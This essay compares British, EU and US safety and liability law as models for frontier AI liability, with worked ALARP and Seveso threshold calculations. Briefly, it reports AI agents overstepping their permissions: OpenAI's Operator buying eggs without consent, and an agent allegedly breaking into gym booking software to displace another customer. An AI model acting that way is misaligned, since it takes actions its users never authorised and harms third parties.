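# Major-hazard rules and general safety duties as models for AI liability

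## Two kinds of safety law and the question for AI

Law on dangerous activities comes in two kinds. A major-hazard regime covers only activities that could cause a large accident, and usually applies once an operator passes a set threshold, such as a quantity of toxic chemicals on one site. A general safety duty requires whoever runs an activity to protect people against all its risks, from a gas explosion to a broken stair. Legislators now have to choose between these patterns for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. They could limit a developer's duties to catastrophes, or make the developer answerable for every harm it could have foreseen.

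Drafts of both kinds of law are circulating in the US Congress. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026) describes a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would require large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), and licensed outside bodies would assess their defences against dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 is much broader. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), reads it as creating a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, enforced through lawsuits over property damage, physical injury, financial loss, damage to reputation and psychological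 anguish.

A law that covers only catastrophes needs a threshold of deaths, injuries or damage above which harm counts as catastrophic. A confidential proposal from the AI company Anthropic would block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The everyday failures of AI products fall far below that threshold. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes several. Amazon's Alexa voice assistant suggested that a child touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. Air Canada's chatbot gave a bereaved customer the wrong rules for a discounted fare, and a Canadian tribunal found the airline responsible. Operator, an AI agent from OpenAI, spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission.

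OpenAI faces far graver allegations in a dozen lawsuits, which claim that ChatGPT contributed to wrongful death, mental distress and a "dangerous public nuisance", as Axios reported in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). A single death would still fall below Anthropic's threshold.

### Before the accident and after it

Some safety rules apply before anything has gone wrong. A regulator can require a chemical plant to fit valves, train staff and file documents, and can penalise the plant for failing to do so even if nothing has leaked. Other rules apply only after someone has been harmed, and determine who pays. Lawyers call the first kind ex ante and the second ex post. The distinction is not sharp, since a company that expects to pay for leaks has a reason to fit valves even if no inspector orders it to.

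Where no legislature has acted, the after-the-fact rules apply by default. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that tort law, the largely judge-made law under which injured people sue, covers a new technology automatically, while advance regulation of AI development remains "anemic". This default has two serious gaps. First, a company may be judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages for which it is liable, and beyond the point of bankruptcy a larger disaster costs its owners nothing extra. Second, Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and concludes that liability on its own is "in certain respects perverse" and that AI needs advance regulation as well. But to regulate in advance, somebody has to know which precautions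 to require, and that is harder for a new AI model than for chlorine.

Safety laws also differ in who brings the case and who receives the money. Inspectors or prosecutors enforce regulatory and criminal duties, which are owed to the state, and any fine goes to the public purse. Civil liability is owed to the victim, who sues and collects damages. The European Union has both kinds of law for AI. Regulators can fine companies under its AI Act for failing to disclose certain AI interactions or to label AI-generated content, Axios notes, while a product-liability directive makes it easier, from December 2026, for people to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

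Breaking a regulatory duty does not automatically give the victim a civil claim. Under section 47 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the Act's general duties confer no right to sue, but any right to sue that exists apart from the Act remains. If an employee loses a hand in an unguarded machine, the employer may be convicted and fined, but the employee must still bring a separate claim to recover anything.

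### Negligence and strict liability

Civil claims divide further by whether the claimant must prove fault. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused the injury by doing so. Under strict liability, the claimant must still prove that the defendant's activity caused the harm but does not have to prove fault, and careful conduct is no defence.

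Suppose a demolition firm takes every sensible precaution, but its blast still cracks the house next door. In negligence the neighbour recovers nothing, because the firm was careful. Under strict liability the firm pays, so the business that chose to take the risk bears the cost of harm that care could not prevent. US law applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, which pose a serious risk even when everyone takes care, and blasting is the textbook case.

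Ramakrishnan finds that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. Product liability, which is partly strict, would apply if software counted as a product, but no state court has clearly resolved whether it does. Most scholars who write on AI liability would prefer a stricter rule than negligence. Ramakrishnan disagrees because a powerful model produces large benefits for people who never pay the developer, so a developer charged for all the harm may withhold useful capabilities. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful.

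Negligence puts a heavier burden on the victim, who has to prove that a company was careless even though outsiders cannot see its methods and norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still forming. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, suggested a partial solution to Axios. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that fact without examining the software. Ramakrishnan would add a similar inference to negligence law, so that a clear malfunction would be enough to put the case before a jury.

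That inference would not help everyone. Negligence law recognises a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer's carelessness causes its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, and under existing doctrine the customer has no negligence claim against anybody. Ordinary tort law is broad, but it does not impose a duty to avoid every foreseeable harm, so a legislature that wanted such a duty would have to enact it.

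### The four precedents

Four older bodies of law serve as models in the debate over AI liability. The British Act of 1974 imposes a general safety duty on employers, which they owe to their employees and members of the public. Its regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), summarises the duty in *Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974*. The Seveso rules, named after the Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976, are a major-hazard regime now contained in the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012). Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities grew out of court decisions, mostly about explosives and similar hazards. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 arranges insurance for US nuclear accidents and imposes a liability cap, a legal limit on the total that victims of one accident can recover. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses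 US reactors, explains the scheme in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025).

| Precedent | What triggers it | What it requires | Who enforces it | Payment to victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 (Great Britain) | Employing people, and some kinds of self-employed work | Safety "so far as is reasonably practicable": every precaution, unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes | HSE and local authorities, by inspection and prosecution | None under the Act; victims must find another ground to sue |
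| Seveso rules, Directive 2012/18/EU (European Union) | Dangerous substances on site above listed quantities | "All necessary measures" against major accidents; at larger quantities, also a safety report showing that the operator has identified and controlled them | Authorities in each member state, by inspection and penalties | None under the directive; a separate law deals with environmental damage |
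| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities (United States) | Harm from an activity whose serious risk remains even when everyone takes care | No particular precaution; the defendant pays whether or not it was at fault | Injured people, in the civil courts | Yes, if they prove causation and the defendant can pay |
| Price-Anderson Act, as the NRC describes it (United States) | An accident at a commercial nuclear plant, or in transporting its fuel or waste | $500 million of insurance per reactor site, plus a share of larger losses from every licensee | The NRC, through its licensees' obligations; victims claim against the insurance | Yes, up to a cap of more than $16 billion; beyond that, Congress considers further relief |

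The British Act and the Seveso rules are mainly preventive and don't provide compensation. Strict liability and Price-Anderson deal with payment for harm rather than specific safety measures, which for US reactors come from the NRC's other rules. The four are therefore not simple alternatives, and one plant can be subject to several at once. A large British chemical works has to meet the general duty of the 1974 Act and the domestic regulations that implement Seveso, and its injured neighbours can still sue. Directive 2012/18/EU allows for this overlap. It applies without prejudice to EU law on health and safety at work, and its preamble cites a 2004 directive on environmental liability as relevant to environmental damage from a major accident.

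The same layering has appeared in Congress. In October, Trahan, co-author of the June draft on catastrophic risks, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Her office says the June draft would preserve common-law remedies, including product liability claims. A legislature can thus keep the duty to prevent harm narrow while leaving the courts open to smaller claims, or even widening access to them. It can decide how far that duty should reach separately from who pays for which harms, and up to what amount.

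Payment rules can serve purposes besides compensation. The NRC credits the liability cap with helping to attract private investment in nuclear power. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, while supporters reply that the scheme guarantees a source of compensation that ordinary litigation might not provide, or not as quickly. A similar scheme for AI would protect developers as well as victims.

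### Why frontier AI is an awkward fit

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs. A developer trains it on data, which produces a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. Until recently the commercially important models were narrow: one might drive a car and another diagnose disease, but no single model did both. Ramakrishnan contrasts these with foundation models, which developers train on much of the text of the internet and then refine for many kinds of work. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models, and laws often identify them by the amount of computing power used to train them. They answer questions, write software, and increasingly act as agents, carrying out plans on a computer with little supervision.

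This range of uses is the first obstacle to borrowing from older law. A Seveso inspector can look up a substance in an annex and compare the quantity on site with the threshold listed there. A model's danger depends largely on what people ask it to do, and the same skill can protect or harm. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. Such a list can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. The computing power used to train a model is at best an indirect guide to the harm people could do with it.

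Misuse also makes it harder to decide who should answer for an accident. When a storage tank bursts, the operator is the obvious defendant. Axios reports a case from Australia in which a man asked his AI agent to get him a place in a fully booked gym class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took another customer's place. Blame could fall on the user, the developer of the model, the cloud company that hosts it or the business that customised it. Nuclear law avoids a similar problem through channelling, which directs all claims for an accident, or all the cost of meeting them, to one party. Whether AI has an equally natural candidate is debatable. Lior told Axios that frontier developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying the models may deserve a share when their own choices contribute to the harm.

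A reactor also stays in one place, whereas a model's weights are a computer file that a thief can copy or a developer can publish. Once copies have spread to other countries, the developer has no practical way to recall them. The Seveso rules do provide for accidents whose effects cross a border, but the plant itself remains within reach of one country's inspectors. In private law, product liability generally depends on commercial sale or distribution, so Ramakrishnan expects it to miss harm from stolen weights, many open releases and models that a company runs only internally. Negligence could cover all of these, but a judgment against a developer would not retrieve a copied file.

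The hardest problem may be how poorly anyone understands the ways AI systems fail. A Seveso safety report has to describe possible major-accident scenarios and analyse their risks, which operators can do because of long experience with how chemicals burn, leak and react. AI developers have no comparable catalogue of failures. Operator bought eggs even though OpenAI had built in safeguards against irreversible actions without the user's express permission, and Haykel concludes from the case that AI agents may cause harm even without grossly negligent design. A victim suing in negligence would then have to name a reasonable precaution that the developer missed, when perhaps nobody yet knows of one. A regulator would face the same ignorance earlier, when asking developers for a list of accident scenarios. Ramakrishnan observes that society for now relies heavily on the developers themselves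 to discover these risks, so the list would depend on what they had chosen to investigate.

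## The "reasonably practicable" duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act

Until 1974 British safety law consisted mostly of detailed rules for particular workplaces. Separate statutes covered factories, mines, offices and farms, and specified which machines employers had to fence or how they had to light a staircase. In 1970 the employment secretary, Barbara Castle, called this approach inadequate. A committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, then reviewed the system.

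The Robens report of 1972 counted nine groups of statutes, with nearly 500 sets of regulations under them. It argued that there was too much law, that much of it was obsolete or hard to understand, and that its volume encouraged people to treat safety as the inspectors' job. Detailed rules also date quickly, because a rule about guarding one type of press does not cover the machine that replaces it until somebody drafts another rule. The committee proposed a single statute that would set broad goals for every workplace and leave the methods largely to employers and workers. Regulations and codes of practice would add detail where it helped.

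Accident figures played little part in this reasoning. About 1,000 people died at work each year, but Alan Spence's *What difference did Robens make?* (2022) found that no sudden deterioration had prompted the reform. Deaths of employees had fallen by about a third in the decade to 1970, and Britain compared well with other countries. Spence, a former chief statistician of HSE, notes that the committee simply thought it prudent to consider whether safety had reached "some sort of plateau". Another problem was that no safety statute covered about a fifth of the workforce.

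### What the Act requires

Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* obliges every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". It lists some of what this includes, such as safe machinery, safe handling of substances, training and supervision. The list does not limit the general duty, so an employer cannot defend itself by arguing that no rule mentioned the hazard. Employers must also consult any safety representatives appointed by recognised trade unions, and most must put their safety policy in writing.

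Section 3 requires an employer to run its business so that people who are not its employees, including contractors, customers and neighbours, do not face risks to their health or safety, again so far as is reasonably practicable. The older statutes protected these people poorly. Mining law, for example, had no rules on the stability of tips in 1966, when a National Coal Board waste tip slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children.

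Under section 6, anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that it will be safe when people set, use, clean or maintain it. They must arrange any necessary testing, tell users how to operate the article safely, and update that information if a serious new risk emerges. Designers and manufacturers must also carry out any research needed to discover risks and, so far as is reasonably practicable, to eliminate or reduce them. This duty to look for unknown risks is the part of the Act closest to what some people now want from AI developers.

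However, Section 6 covers articles for use at work, so a product sold only to households generally falls outside it. It applies only to matters within the company's control. A manufacturer may rely on other people's research where that is reasonable, and a customer can take over part of the responsibility for safe design by promising in writing to take specified precautions.

Breaching any of these duties is a crime under section 33. The higher courts can impose unlimited fines on companies and send individuals to prison for up to two years. Under section 37, a director is also guilty if the company committed the offence with the director's consent or through their neglect. Without going to court, inspectors can order an employer to put something right or, where they see a risk of serious injury, to stop the activity.

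Once the prosecution proves that the defendant owed the duty and failed to ensure safety, section 40 requires the defendant to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The Court of Appeal upheld this reversal of the usual burden of proof in *R v Davies* (2002), partly because the employer is usually the one who knows what precautions were available and why it did not take them.

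An injured worker who sues usually has to prove that the employer was negligent, even though the employer may have to prove its innocence in a criminal trial over the same accident. Victims could previously sue for breach of the detailed regulations made under the Act, but since 2013 the bar on civil claims in section 47, which already covered the general duties, has normally covered those regulations too.

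### The gross-disproportion test

The phrase "reasonably practicable" is older than the Act. Its leading interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a claim for damages by the widow of a miner who died when an unsupported stretch of underground roadway collapsed. Mining law required the Board to make such roads secure unless that was not reasonably practicable. The Board cited the cost of supporting every roadway, but the Court of Appeal held that it had not justified leaving this one unsupported.

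HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the court's test, which requires the owner to weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave out the precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly out of proportion to the risk. The court also said that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), from UKOPA, the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, includes that passage.

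An employer may omit a precaution only if C > D × B, where C is its cost, B is the value of the harm it is expected to prevent, and D is a disproportion factor. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis D is 1, so an employer could omit a £150 precaution that prevents £100 of expected harm. If D is 3, the employer must take that precaution and could omit it only if it cost more than £300. Ireland's utilities regulator, whose guidance UKOPA cites, therefore reads the duty as stricter than the ordinary duty of care in negligence.

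Many cases can be decided without a calculation. In HSE's example, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously be proportionate. Safety engineers describe a risk that meets the standard as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE treats that term and the Act's wording as interchangeable, except in formal legal documents.

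### Liability for risk without injury

The offence is exposing people to risk, so a prosecutor doesn't have to wait for an accident. The leading authority is *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993). Inspectors found that the London museum had not properly cleaned and treated the water in its cooling system, which contained the bacterium that causes legionnaires' disease. The prosecution did not show that anyone had fallen ill. The museum argued that the Crown had to prove that bacteria had actually escaped into the air, where passers-by could inhale them. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, holding that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger and that a narrower reading would defeat the Act's preventive purpose.

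*R v Chargot* (2008) dealt with how much a prosecutor must prove about what the employer did wrong. A worker on a Lancashire farm died when the dumper truck he was driving tipped over and its load buried him. A jury convicted his employer, the main contractor and the contractor's director. They appealed, arguing that the prosecution should have identified the precautions they had failed to take. The House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected this argument. It held that the Act requires a result, and that the death was evidence that the defendants had not achieved it. They then had to prove that they had done all that was reasonably practicable. Where nobody has been injured, the prosecutor may need to say more about the risk.

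In *Chargot*, Lord Hope limited the duty to material risks that a reasonable person would recognise and guard against. Employers need not eliminate trivial or fanciful risks, but the duty still extends well beyond proven harm.

### Risk bands and accidents that kill many people

The test in *Edwards* compares a precaution with the risk it removes, but it sets no limit on the risk that may remain if every precaution is too expensive. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets one using three bands of risk, with boundaries based on a person's chance of being killed in a year.

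| Band | Workers | Members of the public | HSE's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Rule out the activity unless the operator can lower the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Accept the risk only if it is ALARP, and review it periodically |
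| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually ask for nothing further, though the legal duty still applies |

The bands are policy and do not appear in the Act. HSE calls the figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In 1999/2000 the annual risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 for workers in agriculture and 1 in 389,000 in the service sector. Public concern can also outweigh a low average risk. The average risk to a member of the public from gas was below one in a million a year, yet HSE took firm enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants.

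Individual risk is a poor measure of disasters. If a chemical works could kill hundreds of neighbours at once, but only very rarely, each neighbour's own annual risk may be tiny. HSE therefore uses a separate criterion for major industrial sites. It treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from studies of the petrochemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

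In practice this numerical criterion has been weaker than the word "intolerable" suggests. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites under Britain's version of the Seveso rules, records a policy of not enforcing risk reduction where the concern is purely societal risk, meaning the number of people who might die together rather than the danger to any one of them. Operators should look for low-cost improvements voluntarily, but larger ones may have to wait until they replace old plant.

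### A worked example: the plant explosion

For risks in the middle band, a company may have to calculate whether a further precaution is worthwhile. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004) reproduces an HSE draft on what such a calculation should contain, with an example. The example concerns how much a company should be prepared to spend to eliminate the risk of a process exploding at a chemical plant. The explosion could kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. Analysts put the chance at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years.

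The draft values a death at £1.25 million, a serious injury at £140,000 and a slight one at £11,000, which puts the explosion's harm to people at £32.8 million. The probability of the explosion over 25 years is about 1 in 4,000, so the expected harm, and therefore the benefit of removing the risk, is £8,200. Because the consequences would be so severe, the draft multiplies this by a disproportion factor of 10 and concludes that it might be reasonable to spend up to about £82,000. A company that wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it.

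The values have changed since then. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost of a workplace death at £2,264,000. Its injury categories are based on time off work and do not exactly match the old ones, so below, the value for seven or more days' absence represents a serious injury and the value for a shorter absence represents a slight one.

| Outcome | Expected harm over 25 years, 2004 draft | Expected harm over 25 years, current values |
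|---|---|---|
| 20 deaths | £6,250 | £11,320 |
| 40 serious injuries | £1,400 | £456 |
| 200 slight injuries | £550 | £65 |
| Total | £8,200 | £11,841 |
| Total multiplied by 10 | £82,000 | About £118,000 |

The new injury figures are probably too low for the victims of an explosion, since a fairly modest injury can keep someone off work for a week. Keeping the 2004 values for injuries would raise the limit to about £133,000. Either way, the company need not spend even half a per cent of the monetary value placed on the harm the explosion would do to people, because the explosion is so unlikely.

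The estimated frequency therefore matters far more than the price of a life. If the true chance were 3 in 100,000 a year, the original limit would rise from £82,000 to £246,000. The 2004 draft warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and tells companies to test how far their conclusions depend on such assumptions. Where nobody can estimate a precaution's benefit with enough confidence, UKOPA recommends the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty alone does not justify doing nothing.

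HSE's draft also restricts how companies may weigh costs against benefits. They can count the cost of installing and running a safety measure, and production they lose permanently, but not production they postpone. They must subtract any savings, such as avoided damage to the plant. They may discount future costs more heavily than future safety benefits, which favours safety when much of the cost lies in the future. No calculation can justify an intolerable risk. Nor can a calculation excuse a company from following established good practice, unless the company has an alternative that is clearly at least as effective.

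### The complaint that the standard is vague

The answer in the example depends on a factor of 10, which does not appear in the Act. With a factor of 2, the limit would have been £16,400, and a £50,000 safety system would have been optional instead of compulsory. HSE concedes in its guidance to inspectors on cost-benefit analysis that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and that it has no formula of its own. Its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The pipeline operators recommend a factor of 10 to their members unless a company has already chosen its own.

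An employer can't know for certain that it has complied until a court agrees. This is a serious objection to a criminal offence, especially one where the defendant carries much of the burden of proof.

Most employers, however, never have to choose a factor. Where established good practice fits the situation, HSE expects them to follow it and regards the decision as straightforward. The Act also lets HSE approve codes of practice. If a defendant did not follow a relevant code, the court will treat the breach as proved unless the defendant shows that it complied with the duty in some other way. The codes restore much of the certainty of the old detailed rules but leave employers free to use another method. The standard is least certain where good practice does not yet exist or is out of date, so the complaint is strongest for new technologies.

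The European Commission brought a different challenge to the wording before the European Court of Justice in *Commission v United Kingdom* (2007). An EU directive required employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect related to work, and the Commission argued that "so far as is reasonably practicable" unlawfully weakened that duty by letting employers plead cost. Britain replied that the qualification was a narrow defence which the employer had to prove. The court dismissed the case, holding that the directive did not require liability without fault and that the Commission had not shown that the British wording fell short of it.

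The judgment is more useful against the criticism that the standard is too lenient than against the criticism that it is vague. The court established that a legislature can qualify a duty to ensure safety in this way without making the duty meaningless, at least on the evidence the Commission had put forward. But it did not define gross disproportion or say how large D should be.

### Workplace deaths since 1974

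Britain recorded 651 deaths in reported workplace accidents in 1974, according to a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1979). HSE (2026) reported 126 in the year to March 2026, or 0.37 per 100,000 workers. That is provisionally the lowest annual number on record, excluding the years affected by the coronavirus pandemic.

The two totals are not strictly comparable. Official figures from 1978 include accidents that employers did not have to report under the older laws, which raised that year's provisional count from 498 to 621. Spence adjusted the series for changes in coverage and the size of the workforce, and found that the rate of fatal injury fell by 88% between 1974 and 2019/20. Most of the improvement came before 2010. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) still shows a downward trend, but a slower one.

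It is much harder to say how much of this is due to the Act, because Britain also lost much of its most dangerous work. Around 150 workers a year were killed in mining and quarrying alone in the late 1960s, about as many as in the entire economy by the late 2010s. Manufacturing's share of employment fell from 27% to below 8%. The best estimate of the effect of such changes comes from research for HSE, summarised by Spence, which covered major injuries and those that kept people off work for more than three days, but not deaths. It found that injury rates fell by about a third between 1986 and 2003, and that the move to safer occupations alone would have produced a fall of about 20%. On those figures, some 60% of the improvement came from changes in the jobs people did.

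Construction offers a rough check because its share of employment has fallen only slightly, from 7.4% in 1974 to 6.5% in recent years. Hansard (1978) records 166 construction deaths in 1974. The annual average over the five years to March 2026 was 37. The closure of mines and factories can't explain this fall of more than three-quarters, but better equipment and emergency medicine may have contributed as much as the law.

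Comparisons with other countries provide weaker evidence for the Act's effect. Britain's rate of fatal injury fell by 4.8% a year between 1974 and 2019/20, compared with 4.4% in France, 4.7% in Poland and 4.5% in Spain over broadly similar periods. Britain's rate had already been falling by 3.5% a year before the Robens report. The evidence is stronger for non-fatal injuries, which fell by 4% a year in Britain, faster than in France, Spain or the United States but slightly slower than in Germany. Spence concludes that the post-Robens regime deserves part of the credit, especially for non-fatal injuries. The comparison is imperfect because Spence did not examine how the other countries' safety laws worked, and EU members have had their own general duty on employers since 1989.

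In 2006 the Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, made a bolder estimate. It credited accident prevention with saving some 5,000 workers' lives since 1974, after allowing for the move away from heavy industry (*HSC reports on U.K. safety record*, Business Insurance, 2006). Given the international evidence, many of those lives might have been saved under a different law.

The death count also omits most work-related deaths because it excludes road accidents and disease. HSE estimates that past exposure at work, mainly to chemicals and dust, causes around 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer. Many of those exposures happened decades ago, so today's deaths don't show how safe current practice is. Spence found too little data to judge whether the Act had made a difference to work-related illness in general.

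Annual deaths also cannot measure how well the general duty controls rare disasters. In 1988, during a period when the underlying rate of fatal injury was fairly stable, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, more than the number of workers who died in accidents in 2025/26. Spence left such hazards for separate study, which would have to rely on warning signs such as oil and gas leaks.

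## The Seveso rules on major chemical accidents

The Seveso rules take their name from an accident on 10 July 1976 at a factory in Meda, north of Milan, that made trichlorophenol, a chemical used in herbicides and fungicides. A reaction ran out of control, and the heat produced TCDD, a highly toxic dioxin, which escaped in a cloud and drifted over the neighbouring town of Seveso. *Seveso, 50 years on* (Magenta, 2026) attributes the accident partly to higher production rates and poor management of procedures.

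The public learned slowly what had escaped. Scientists analysed samples only after leaves had fallen and small animals had died on 14 July, according to n-tv's *Als die Dioxin-Wolke über Seveso zog* (2026). On the fiftieth anniversary, Italian President Sergio Mattarella spoke of reticence and very grave concealment, according to il Giornale's *Disastro di Seveso, 50 anni fa la fuoriuscita di diossina* (2026).

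*Risk for animal and human health related to the presence of dioxins* puts the release at up to 30 kilograms of TCDD. According to *A comparative assessment of major international disasters*, about 37,000 people lived in the contaminated zones, including 736 in the most contaminated one, and around 200 children developed chloracne, a skin disease. Nobody died at the time, but farmers lost many animals and the land became unusable.

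According to Farmer's *Manual of European Environmental Policy* (2012), the accident led the European Parliament to press for legislation, and the first Seveso directive followed in 1982. Explosions and fires elsewhere, including one at Flixborough in England in 1974, had already raised doubts about existing controls. Britain, Italy and the Netherlands were preparing their own laws, and the European Commission wanted comparable procedures in every country. France delayed agreement for 18 months because it feared that duties towards neighbouring states might later extend to its nuclear power stations.

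Later disasters widened the law. After a leak of methyl isocyanate at Bhopal in India killed at least 3,000 people in 1984, an amendment lowered the thresholds for several substances. Another amendment covered more warehouses after chemicals spilled into the Rhine from a site near Basel in 1986. A new directive in 1996 added land-use planning and made safety reports public. An amendment in 2003 extended the rules on explosives and ammonium nitrate after explosions at a fireworks depot in Enschede and a fertiliser plant in Toulouse. The current directive, from 2012, updated the list of substances to match a new international system for classifying chemicals and tightened the rules on inspections and public information.

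The list of regulated dangers has therefore tended to grow after people died from something that was missing from it or whose threshold quantity was set too high. However, the Commission reviewed 130 major accidents since 1982 and concluded that existing knowledge and proper management could have prevented 95% of them, so ignorance of chemistry was seldom the main cause.

### Thresholds and the addition rule

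Directive 2012/18/EU applies to an "establishment", meaning the whole area under one operator's control. An annex lists 48 named substances or groups of substances, along with general categories such as flammable gases, and most entries have two thresholds in tonnes. Reaching the lower threshold puts a site in the lower tier, which has basic duties, and reaching the higher one moves it to the upper tier, which has many more.

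The operator must count the largest quantity likely to be on site at any one time. It must also count substances that could foreseeably form if a process went out of control. The second requirement matters for a case like Seveso, where a runaway reaction produced the dioxin. One kilogram of dioxins puts a site straight into the upper tier. The threshold for methyl isocyanate is 150 kilograms.

Suppose that a chemical works keeps 15 tonnes of chlorine and 100 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia. Each quantity exceeds the lower-tier threshold but falls short of the upper one. If the law looked at each substance separately, the site would stay in the lower tier. To prevent this, the directive has an addition rule. The operator divides the quantity of each substance (q) by its threshold (Q) and adds the results. The site belongs to the upper tier if

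q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

| Substance | Quantity on site | Lower-tier threshold | Upper-tier threshold | Share of upper-tier threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 15 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 25 tonnes | 0.6 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 100 tonnes | 50 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 0.5 |
| Total | | | | 1.1 |

The total exceeds 1, so the works is an upper-tier site. Operators do this calculation separately for dangers to health, physical dangers such as fire, and dangers to the environment, and a site is upper-tier if any of the three totals is 1 or more. Chlorine and ammonia count together in the health calculation because both are toxic to inhale.

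If the operator cut its chlorine stock to 12 tonnes, the total would fall to 0.98 and the site would drop into the lower tier. The operator would no longer have to write a safety report, even though the danger to the neighbours would be only slightly smaller. The rule still gives companies a reason to store less. It could also give them a reason to move the same stock to a second site, since the thresholds apply to each establishment separately.

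The directive would not apply at all to a plant that held nine tonnes of chlorine and no other listed substance, although that much chlorine could still kill people. Any threshold creates gaps like this, including one based on the computing power used to train an AI model.

### What the operator and the authorities must do

Operators in both tiers have a basic obligation to take "all necessary measures" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and they must be able to prove to the regulator at any time that they have done so. British employers bear a similar burden of proof under the 1974 Act, but they have to meet it in court after a prosecution has begun, while a Seveso operator may have to meet it during a routine inspection.

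| Duty | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator of the site and its substances | Yes | Yes |
| Write and follow a prevention policy | Yes | Yes |
| Submit a safety report | No | Yes, with a review at least every five years |
| Prepare emergency plans | Not under the specific rules on these plans | Yes, with a test at least every three years |
| Inform neighbours without waiting for a request | No | Yes, at least every five years |
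| Normal maximum interval between site visits | Three years | One year |

If the chlorine and ammonia works were new, its operator would have to notify the regulator a reasonable time before starting construction. The notification gives the quantity and physical form of each substance, the planned activity, and anything nearby that could cause an accident or make one worse. The operator must also tell the regulator in advance about any significant change, such as a larger ammonia tank.

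The operator must also have a major-accident prevention policy, a written statement of the company's aims and its managers' responsibilities. An upper-tier operator needs a safety management system to put the policy into practice. The system covers matters such as training, maintenance of ageing equipment, changes to the plant, and investigation of near misses.

In the safety report, the operator must describe in detail the possible major-accident scenarios, with their probability or the conditions under which they would occur, and show on a map or something similar which areas each could affect. For the example works, one scenario might be a ruptured chlorine tank with the wind blowing towards a school. The operator must also consider causes outside its control, such as floods and earthquakes, review past accidents involving the same substances and processes, and explain what it has done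 to prevent similar ones.

The regulator must examine the report and give the operator its conclusions before construction or operation begins. The operator proposes measures and the regulator judges them, because the directive doesn't prescribe details such as the thickness of a tank or the type of valve. This works only if the regulator employs people who can find the weak points in an expert's argument. Under the preamble, member states should provide enough qualified inspectors, but the directive sets no number.

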